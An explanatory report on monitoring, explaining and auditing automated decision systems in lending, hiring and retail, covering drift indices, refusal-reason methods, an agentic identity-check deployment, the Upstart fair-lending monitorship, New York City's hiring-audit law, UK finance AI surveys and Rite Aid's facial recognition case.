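Suppose the bank divided its original applicants into five equal bands, and the shares are now 25, 20, 20, 20 and 15 percent.

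| Band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 × ln(1.25) = 0.0112 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 20% each | 20% each | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln(0.75) = 0.0144 |
| Total | | | 0.026 |

Increases and decreases don't cancel out, because the two parts of each product always have the same sign.

By convention, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who argue for replacing these rules of thumb with a statistical test. The rules use the same thresholds regardless of the number of applicants. With five bands and a very large original sample, a month with 200 applicants has a 5 percent chance of giving an index above 0.047 even if nothing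 has changed. With 10,000 applicants, that level falls to about 0.001. An index of 0.026 could therefore easily be due to chance at a small lender, but at a large bank it would almost certainly reflect a real change, though perhaps one too small to matter.

A very small band can also cause a false alarm, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out. If a band expected to contain 0.1 percent of applicants contains 3 percent, that alone adds almost 0.1 to the index. If the expected or actual share of a band is zero, the index becomes infinite.

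Banks can calculate the same index for each input, and the results may differ sharply from the index for the scores. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) trained a model on 2008 loans from the online lender Lending Club and followed it until 2018. The index for the inputs was above 0.50 from 2009 onwards, while the index for the scores was 0.014 in 2009 and reached 0.759 by 2018. A bank that watched only the scores would have seen nothing unusual in 2009. This was a stress test, since few lenders would leave a model unchanged for a decade.

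A high index doesn't show that the model has got worse. In *CredWise* (2026), the index for one input, the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using, rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018. According to the paper, this rise doesn't establish that the model got worse or what caused the change. A successful advertising campaign among people with good credit could raise the index.

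The index can also miss a real change in risk, which is more dangerous. If default rates double in every band but the mix of applicants stays the same, as could have happened in the calibration example, the index is exactly zero. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of every measure that uses only the distribution of inputs or scores. The bank needs data on actual defaults to detect a change in the relationship between score and default.

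### Late and missing outcomes

The bank in the example waits 12 months for the full result of each loan. In December 2026, its newest complete results are for loans made in December 2025, when economic conditions may have been different.

A bank can get an earlier warning that a credit model is performing poorly by counting missed payments in the first three months of each loan and comparing the count with that for earlier loans at the same age. This works less well for borrowers who keep up with payments at first and run into trouble later. Some monitoring tools estimate current performance from the model's confidence scores, but that estimate relies on the calibration that the bank is trying to check. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* observes that such estimates become less reliable when a firm most needs them.

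Refused applicants are a harder problem, because however long a lender waits, it never learns whether they would have repaid. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, 8.7 percent of all applicants would default. An earlier lending policy accepted 69 percent of applicants, and 3.3 percent of those accepted defaulted. This implies a default rate of about 21 percent among those it refused.

Despite the missing outcomes, a model can still learn from accepted borrowers if there are enough of them and the old policy used only information in the credit record. Borrowers with the same record should then default at the same rate, whether or not the policy would usually have accepted them. But if underwriters also relied on something they didn't record, such as a convincing explanation for a missed payment, the people they accepted with poor records were probably better risks than others with the same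 records. A model trained on those loans will underestimate how often the others default.

Lenders can buy data on how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but the data cover only people who managed to borrow elsewhere. They can also lend to a small random sample of people they would normally refuse. If a bank made 500 such loans of $1,000 and 100 borrowers defaulted, the default rate for this group would probably be between 17 and 24 percent. The bank could lose up to $100,000 in principal, and it would have to decide whether it was fair to lend to people who would probably struggle to repay.

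### Correcting or withdrawing a model

When a model's performance declines, the bank can rescale the estimates, add a manual correction that the Federal Reserve calls an overlay, or rebuild the model. An overlay might add 2 percentage points to the estimated default rate in a region where a large employer has closed. Overlays are quick to apply, but a bank that keeps adding them ends up running a different model from the one its validators approved.

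The bank should decide before launch which results would make it withdraw the model, since people find it easier to excuse bad results once the business depends on the model. It also needs a replacement ready, such as the previous model or enough underwriters to take over. Other models may use the score as an input, so the bank's inventory should show what else would stop working. The bank should keep the retired model in working order because an applicant may challenge a refusal long afterwards.

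### Working out the reasons for a refusal

US lenders have to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to calculate these reasons from a complex model. They worked at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. The method, called Baseline Shapley, has four steps:

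1. Choose a reference, which is the record of someone the model would approve.
2. Replace the reference's details with the refused applicant's, one factor at a time, and note how much the estimated risk changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of factors, because the effect of one factor can depend on which others have already changed.
4. Average the changes for each factor. The averages add up to the whole gap between the two scores, and the factors with the largest averages become the reasons.

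Related details have to change together, so Sudjianto and Burakov treat a person's credit limit, balance and share of the limit in use as one factor. Changing only one of them would create an impossible record. With six factors there are 64 mixtures of the two records, so a computer can do the whole calculation quickly.

The result can still be unhelpful to the applicant, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits add 4 points of risk only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is on the record.

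| Factor | Share of the gap | Reduction in risk from fixing this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would list the late payments and the recent applications. But the applicant would gain most by using less of the credit limit, and the letter would not prompt them to check whether the credit record overstated that use.

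The lender could instead rank factors by the effect of fixing each one alone, but this can also fail. If either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its choice of method by the letter's purpose.

The choice of reference group has an even larger practical effect. Sudjianto, who was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers, and Burakov compared simulated refused applicants both with a random sample of people who had only just passed and with the people in that category most similar to each applicant. Switching between these groups changed the main reason for refusal for 32 percent of applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true risks changed it for only about 7 percent.

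In one deliberately extreme case, the main reason changed with the comparison group, although the applicant and the model stayed the same. The applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of their credit limit. People in the random sample also used 53 percent on average, so the late payment was the main reason. People in the similar group had late payments too but used only 27 percent of their limits, so credit use was the main reason.

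Federal rules allow lenders to compare an applicant either with people who just passed or with all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the pass mark because it shows where the applicant fell short. Nair and colleagues' illustration used a much stronger record, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. A reference close to the pass mark seems better for a letter meant to help someone qualify.

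### Whether explanation methods agree

Baseline Shapley is one of a family of methods called SHAP. A common alternative, LIME, makes many small changes to a record and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs for a credit model but ranked them differently. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. This comparison covered the model as a whole, not individual refusals. On a set of German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared only six of its top ten inputs with the SHAP methods.

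*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that explanation methods often calculate different quantities, so they shouldn't be expected to agree. These disagreements therefore don't show that either method is broken. A lender that gets two different answers should first check whether both methods used the same reference and the same grouping of inputs.

The reasons a bank gives for refusing an applicant can also change when it replaces its model with an equally good one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made equivalent predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of the comparisons, the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs, and in 8 percent they had none of the three in common. Even a modest difference of one input in three could change what a refused applicant tries to fix.

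Different tests of an explanation can give conflicting results. Suppose a bankruptcy and very high debts would each be enough for the model to refuse a loan, and the refusal letter names only the bankruptcy. If the tester makes everything else on the record good, the model still refuses, so the bankruptcy was a sufficient reason. If the tester instead removes only the bankruptcy, the model still refuses because of the debts. The lender needs both tests to discover that the letter is accurate but incomplete.

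A lender should choose its method, reference and grouping before launch, record why, and have validators approve any change. Otherwise staff could try several methods and send out whichever reasons were least likely to lead to a complaint.

A language model is not a good source of the reasons for a lender's refusal. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had language models decide real US mortgage applications and compared their reasons for refusal with the lenders' own. Average similarity was between 0.21 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model and a lender each gave two reasons and had one in common, the score would be 0.33. These mismatches show that a lender couldn't use these models to write letters about decisions that its staff or scoring model had made. The models were small, however, and a mismatch doesn't prove that a model misdescribed its own decision.

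### A language-model system for checking identities

The US guidance on bank models leaves out generative AI, so lenders have to adapt these practices themselves. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a system they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. One AI agent coordinates four others, which check identity documents, fetch credit-bureau data, look up the rules on bank payments and decide whether the applicant needs extra checks. The system then passes the applicant, rejects them or refers them to staff.

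Before the new system, staff and simple rules handled about 100 cases a day, with a median time of two to three days. The new system resolved about four in five cases on the same day. Staff finished the rest within a week, so some of those applicants may have waited longer than before.

The system has to meet five requirements while it runs:

1. Every step carries the same case number.
2. Each agent can use only the tools that its task requires.
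3. Every decision that depends on a policy uses the current, approved version.
4. The language model receives only selected fields, after other software has removed personal data.
5. An auditor who has only the case number can reconstruct the tools, policies and factors behind the decision.

A checking program reads the log for each case, looks for gaps in the numbered steps and tests the five requirements. Guda and colleagues prove that it marks a case as complete if and only if the case meets all five. Any other case goes to a person. The program can therefore determine compliance in this sense from the record of a single case, without searching the whole log.

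The proof is short, largely because the program tests much the same conditions that define compliance. The proof assumes that no agent can use a tool or a language model without leaving a record, that the log contains every necessary field and that nobody can alter it. It also assumes that the lists of permitted tools and approved policies are correct. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that a case with a perfect record can still end in the wrong decision about someone's identity.

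An outdated policy caused the most serious failure reported in the paper. The lender's compliance team had dropped the extra checks for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying them because they were still using the old policy from the document store. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The paper is inconsistent about the cause. It attributes the failure to the delay while the new policy waited for a person to approve it, but elsewhere describes that approval step as a remedy introduced after the failure.

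In either case, the proof would not have helped much. If the old policy was still marked as approved and in force, the checking program would have found nothing wrong. Guda and colleagues suggest that when a newer version is awaiting approval, the system should send the affected cases to staff. That would prevent a repeat, provided the compliance team delivers new policies promptly.

The logs were also inadequate at first because they recorded each use of a tool but not the case it belonged to. An auditor who started from a rejected applicant couldn't reliably find the checks and documents behind the rejection. The developers had to change and retest every tool so that it recorded the case number. Requiring this before anyone built the tools would have taken less work.

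Roughly one applicant in nine couldn't use the system, because it required both a working mobile number and a working email address. The lender decided another route would cost too much. The four-in-five figure excludes these applicants because they never became cases. When they are included, the system resolved about 71 percent of applications on the same day.

This is a report by practitioners on their own system, and the lender's records are confidential. Its account of the failures is more useful than its speed figures, since people seldom invent faults in their own work. But it gives no rate of wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected identities. The lender might eventually notice some impostors because they don't repay, but honest people whom the system rejected may go elsewhere. To measure both kinds of error, staff would have to recheck a random sample of automated decisions without seeing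 the system's answers.

### What ClearBank and Zafin have published

ClearBank's *Safeguarding generative AI use cases in a regulated fintech banking API*, an undated account on the UK government's website, describes how the British bank checks three uses of language models. The models sort client enquiries and complaints, compare internal policies for inconsistencies, and summarise whether a prospective client meets the bank's criteria. The bank evaluates all three uses in the same way, testing whether the system finds the right documents, answers correctly, invents facts or produces offensive text. Staff also review answers.

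ClearBank can trace each answer to its source documents and the exact model version. Such tracing would have helped the identity-check lender find out which policy its agents had used, although it wouldn't have shown that the policy was out of date.

For summaries, ClearBank also uses ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since "The client does meet the criteria" contains six of the seven words in "The client does not meet the criteria" but means the opposite. ClearBank publishes no scores, pass marks or error rates, so readers can't tell from its account how well the systems work.

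Zafin, a Canadian company that sells software to banks, has published figures, mostly on cost. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, all Zafin employees, report on AI agents that helped write the company's own software. The system they evaluate is a Zafin product.

The agents worked on 49 requests for new features. Developers estimated how much effort the agents had saved on each, and team leaders checked the estimates. The estimated savings averaged 38 percent for a complex pricing system and 76 percent for a simpler system that bankers use to negotiate deals. Nobody did the same work without the agents for comparison. People had to step in an average of 2.9 times per request, which suggests that the agents still needed regular supervision.

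Some of Zafin's controls would suit a bank's own language-model components. Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions, and the system records its plans, actions and test results. The company also reruns fixed sets of test tasks on a schedule, which could reveal a decline before customers notice. Daya and colleagues report that these controls stayed in place throughout, but they did not measure the quality of the finished software. A bank considering the product would learn more from comparing the number of faults found after release with the number in similar features that people wrote.

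## What independent audits and industry surveys have found

Guda and colleagues, ClearBank and Zafin all described their own systems. An outside auditor has less reason to overstate how well a system works, but can report only on what the firm or the law makes available.

### What an auditor can examine

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send test buyers to a till, or submit invented refund requests, and count the mistakes | The cause of the mistakes, and how real customers fare |
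| Data and model | Recalculate results for each group, change inputs, train alternative models | What staff do with the output |
| Whole organisation | Interview staff, read logs, follow complaints, check that controls ran | Mistakes that nobody recorded |

An auditor who needs only outputs can work without the firm's permission. For example, a consumer group could send a shop pairs of refund requests that differ only in the customer's name. But it would have to create every case itself, so it would struggle to run the hundreds of tests needed to measure a low error rate. An auditor with the shop's own records could examine a year of refunds in an afternoon.

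Wider access doesn't guarantee a deeper audit. An auditor who spends a week in a bank's offices may read every policy without testing the model.

An audit's result also depends on its criteria. New York City's law on hiring software requires, at a minimum, a comparison of outcomes between groups. For audits under this law, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds criteria for how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks, and treats both as prerequisites for a rigorous comparison. An auditor who used only the legal minimum could give a clean report to a company that would fail the added criteria.

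The firm under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The firm can also get a favourable report from an honest auditor by asking a narrow question. If a lender asks only whether its model uses race as an input, the answer may be no even though the model refuses one group far more often than another. It is harder for a firm to get a misleading report this way if it agrees the criteria with its critics beforehand and promises to publish the result.

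### The impact ratio

Auditors of hiring and lending software often start with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a lender approves 40 percent of applicants in the most successful group and 30 percent in another. The second group's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, which is below the customary threshold of 0.8, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. To reach 0.8, the lender would need to approve at least 32 percent of the second group.

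A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show why the rates differ or whether the lender has broken the law, and it may be due to chance. With 100 applicants in each group, two groups with the same underlying approval rate would show a gap of 10 points or more about 14 percent of the time. With 1,000 in each, a gap that large would almost never happen. In very large samples, even a ratio of 0.98 can be statistically significant, so auditors often require the difference to be large enough to matter as well.

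The ratio can hide a serious difference when most people in both groups get the right result. In NIST's test of Yoti's age estimator, the software wrongly passed 11 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 1.2 percent of the boys, so the error rate was about nine times as high for girls. But if an auditor compares the percentages of teenagers whom the software correctly sends to staff, the ratio is 89/98.8, or 0.90, which is above 0.8.

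Hiring tools that give scores are also difficult to audit, because the auditor has to decide which scores count as selection. New York City's method is to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 20 are all men. The official ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. Filippi and colleagues work for a company that sells AI audits, but the arithmetic is easy to check. An auditor who knows the employer's real cut-off should use that instead of the median.

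### The Upstart review

Upstart is an American platform that uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. It let outsiders publish more about its working credit model, which considers applicants' education, than most lenders have. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that Upstart and similar lenders charged some borrowers more because they had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this.

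That December, Upstart agreed with the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The firm worked with outside statisticians and published four reports, the last of which was *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

The monitor first looked for proxies, meaning inputs that help the model predict mainly because they reveal a trait such as race. It found no sign that any single input was likely to be a proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that they were useful to the model mainly for that reason. The test couldn't rule out proxies that the model creates by combining several inputs.

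The monitor then compared approval rates between groups, using a threshold of 0.90 for the ratio instead of 0.8 and requiring the difference to be statistically significant. It had no record of applicants' race, so it used estimates and left out Native American and multiracial applicants, for whom the estimates were too unreliable. Women had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Only the ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was below the threshold. The public reports omit the exact ratios as commercially sensitive, so readers can't tell how far below it was. Relman Colfax noted that such differences are not unusual in credit models and do not by themselves prove a violation.

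The choice of criteria affected how people described the results. The monitor found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below its threshold for practical importance. The joint announcement, Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), said that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

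### The search for a fairer model

The monitor applied the effects test, whose last step is to determine whether a less discriminatory model would serve the lender's business needs. For this step, it trained many alternatives by changing the model's settings and the combination of inputs. An earlier report of the same title (Relman Colfax, 2022) concentrated on two of these alternatives.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
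|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, and at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The monitor thought Model 2 was probably a viable replacement and did not recommend Model 4. Upstart rejected the monitor's reasoning, and they never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

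Upstart ran both models on the same loans and measured the difference between them. The monitor instead estimated how much the existing model's error would normally vary between samples of loans. It was willing to recommend an alternative model whose error was within that range, which extended about 10 points above the existing model's average.

Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate than another. An unusual batch of loans tends to make both models look worse, so comparing them on the same batch removes much of the noise. A model can be consistently 5 points worse than another and still fall within a 10-point range. But a real difference may be too small to matter in practice, which was the monitor's main argument.

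The monitor had some evidence for this. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the first three months of 2019. However, that is only one quarter of lending, and the monitor had used data from later loans to choose which inputs to remove, which may have made the alternative look more accurate than it was. The monitor also found that Model 2 was as good as Upstart's model at identifying borrowers who would default, but Upstart's error measure also covers early repayment, which reduces investors' returns.

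Upstart replied that investors cared a great deal about accuracy. It typically required an improvement of only 1 point before updating its model, so a loss of 4.8 points would have been significant by its own standards. The estimated 3.6 percent fall in profit wasn't negligible either, although the calculation assumed the existing model's predictions were exactly right, and the monitor knew they were not.

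Better statistics alone couldn't have settled how much profit lenders should give up to approve more Black applicants, but a lender can set a limit before it sees the alternatives. Relman Colfax suggested that lenders could base this limit on the drop in performance they already accept in ordinary monitoring. If a bank would keep using a model whose performance had fallen by 5 percent, it can't easily argue that a 5 percent fall makes a fairer model unacceptable. If lenders accepted no loss at all, they would rarely adopt an alternative, and the monitor warned that even an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing". Since the review ended, the 2026 amendments to Regulation B have weakened the legal pressure on lenders to look for fairer models.

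Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores before testing began. It later said it had a better way to search for fairer models but, because of the cost, would use it mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not verify how well the method worked.

Upstart also replaced its model before the monitor had finished analysing the alternatives, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart use the same method on future versions. Elaborate precautions to protect confidential data caused part of the delay, making the work much slower than an internal test would have been. A company that updates its model every few months needs to repeat such tests itself, with an outsider checking the method and some of the results.

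### New York City's compulsory audits

Upstart agreed to its review, but New York City requires audits of some hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

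The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, normally from records of the tool's past use. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

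Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover them. It applies only to a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and an employer can conclude that its own tool doesn't, because its recruiters treat the score as just one factor among many. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over this as "unfettered". An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains.

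The employers who publish results are also unlikely to be typical. A company that gets a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or reconsider whether the law applies, so the published ratios may be better than those across all tools in use.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's consumer department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

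The department had received only two complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to report a problem, only three reached the right place. Better call handling would help, but people can't complain about software they don't know an employer used. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), job applicants are often unaware of these tools, and the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

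### What carries over to lenders and shops

The weakest part of the New York law is that employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. American credit law avoids this problem because lenders must follow it whatever technology they use. The EU's AI Act is closer to the New York law because companies decide for themselves whether its exemption for narrow tasks applies, although an authority can check their written reasons.

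Banks would also find it harder to stay silent, because examiners can ask for a list of models and the records behind them. Shops have no comparable supervisor. If a refund handler treats some customers worse, the regulator will probably have to rely on complaints, and a customer who is refused has no way of knowing that someone else received a refund. Sending test requests seems a better way to find such problems.

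Missing data is a problem in all these settings. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data requirements and reliability among the main difficulties with the New York audits. American lenders collect applicants' race for mortgages but mostly not for personal loans, so an auditor has to estimate it, as Upstart's monitor did. A shop usually has only a customer's name and address. It could ask a sample of customers for their ethnicity, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

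Most employers in New York never published an audit, so the experience there doesn't show that compulsory audits are useless. A law for shops or lenders would be more likely to work if it required every firm to register its tools, including any the firm considers exempt, and provided the regulator with staff to check the register.

### What a management certificate covers

Suppliers may offer a certificate as evidence that their AI is safe. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to control its AI. An outside certification body checks that the organisation has these and follows them, usually by interviewing staff and examining a sample of records.

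The audit covers the organisation, not any one component. The standard sets no maximum error rate for age estimators or credit models. In principle, a supplier that had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures could hold the certificate even if its age estimator passed 15 percent of 17-year-olds as 25 or over. A shop would still need test results for the version it was buying.

The certificate provides some useful evidence, because a supplier that controls its changes properly is more likely to warn customers before it replaces a model. The buyer should check the certificate's scope, because a company can have one department certified and sell a product from another.

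Some suppliers of assurance also worry about the gap between written procedures and working controls. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Certavixx Technologies warns that compliance "can succeed on paper while failing in operation". It proposes that firms keep records showing that each control worked when the system made a decision, and reassess a system whenever its model, tools or permissions change. It also argues that good results elsewhere should never offset certain failures, such as an emergency stop that nobody has tested. Certavixx has a commercial interest in more assurance work, but the last point is sound, because a bank with excellent training still can't stop a bad payment if its emergency stop doesn't work.

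### How common bounded use is

Audits cover only a few systems, so surveys are the main source of information about what most firms do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, reports the fourth survey by the Bank and the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included questions about AI agents.

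Of the 196 firms, 86 percent used AI. Among the 105, 80 percent had deployed agents, with these levels of autonomy:

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

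A firm can appear in several rows. The last row represents about two firms. Most agents helped staff with office work or coding, while 16 percent of firms used them for automated messages to customers. No more than 9 percent of firms expected to use agents within a year for any of the most sensitive jobs, such as starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

Bounded use therefore seems normal in British finance, at least among the firms that answered. But their answers don't show how tight the bounds are. A refund agent with a £50 limit and one with a £50,000 limit both act "within predefined rules". A firm could also give the same answer whether a guard enforced the rules or somebody had written them into the model's instructions.

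An international survey suggests a similar pattern, with less use of agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 financial firms, technology vendors and public authorities across 151 jurisdictions. The most common uses were internal, led by process automation at 79 percent and data visualisation at 75 percent. According to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, more than half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21 percent had gone beyond a pilot. Firms allowed agents more autonomy in well-defined tasks.

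Much of the difference between 80 percent and 21 percent probably comes from who was surveyed and what they were asked. One firm may count a coding assistant as an agent, while another may count only software that can move money.

### What firms say they check

In the British survey, 94 percent of the 105 firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews or tests for data leaks. So roughly four in ten firms must have had a policy without reporting ongoing monitoring. Some may have monitored systems under another name, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many firms wrote rules before they had a way to check compliance.

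Third parties supplied 39 percent of the AI systems firms reported and 53 percent of those firms considered highly material, up from 33 and 35 percent in 2024. A bank's own validators may therefore often be unable to inspect the data and models behind its most important systems. About a third of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI.

The 2024 edition, a survey of 118 firms, included a direct question about understanding. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. The newer figures on transparency concern a different question, so they don't show whether understanding has improved. The autonomy figures aren't directly comparable either. The 2 percent in 2024 is the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, while the 2 percent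 in 2026 is the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents.

All these answers come from the firms themselves. A compliance manager who fills in the form may not know about a tool the marketing team bought last month. Firms may also be reluctant to admit weak controls to their own regulator, even in a survey that publishes only combined results. Those that completed the longer questionnaire may have used more AI, or kept better records, than those that didn't. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about the participating firms and warn against direct comparison with earlier years, because the respondents and the scope have changed.

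In the Cambridge survey, 53 percent of industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet they reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. Such a rating may be accurate for a small firm that buys a finished product, but "mature" could also mean only that staff use a chatbot every day.

A firm can truthfully report that it has checks even if those checks don't work. The consumer lender whose agents followed an outdated policy had monitoring, but it didn't detect the fault, which internal auditors later found. Regulators would learn more by asking each firm when it last tested its emergency stop and what happened, then comparing a sample of the answers with the firms' logs.

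## Failures in retail, travel and trading

After a serious failure, official orders and judgments often identify the missing check, because a regulator or court can demand the firm's records and publish what it finds. Surveys, by contrast, include only what firms choose to disclose about their controls. The two trading cases and the Post Office case in this section involve ordinary software, but the limits that failed are the same ones a firm would put around an AI component.

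### Rite Aid's face matching

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting and other crimes. The system compared each shopper with a watchlist and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. It could do nothing else, but the company told staff to respond by following customers, telling them to leave or calling the police.

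The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, described the results in a December 2023 complaint. Rite Aid had collected tens of thousands of images for the watchlist. Many were low quality and came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, according to Progressive Grocer's report on the complaint. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff publicly accused innocent customers. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Over one five-day period, a single watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country.

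Rite Aid assumed, without testing, that its facial recognition alerts usually identified the right person. *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, notes that the chain used the system from 2012 to 2020 without assessing its accuracy or bias. According to the complaint, Rite Aid also didn't track false alerts after launch, and one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

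A long facial recognition watchlist produces many more false alerts. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different faces once in 100,000 comparisons, and 1,000 people visit a store each day. With 100 people on the watchlist, the store gets about one false alert a day. With 10,000 people on it, each innocent shopper has a 9.5 percent chance of being wrongly matched, so the store gets about 95 false alerts a day. If two people who are on the list also come in, about 2 percent of the alerts are correct.

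The harm was also uneven. The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face matching were in other areas. Black and Asian shoppers were therefore more likely to be scanned, and the scan was more likely to be wrong. An accuracy test on photographs would have missed the uneven placement of the system, because it resulted from management's choice of stores.

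Rite Aid settled with the FTC under an order that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. To use such a system afterwards, it would first need a programme to monitor the risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The FTC announced that the chief executive also had to certify compliance every year. The order included no fine, and no court tested the allegations, which Rite Aid disputed. The company had already stopped using the technology in 2020 and closed its last stores in 2025, so the ban probably changed little.

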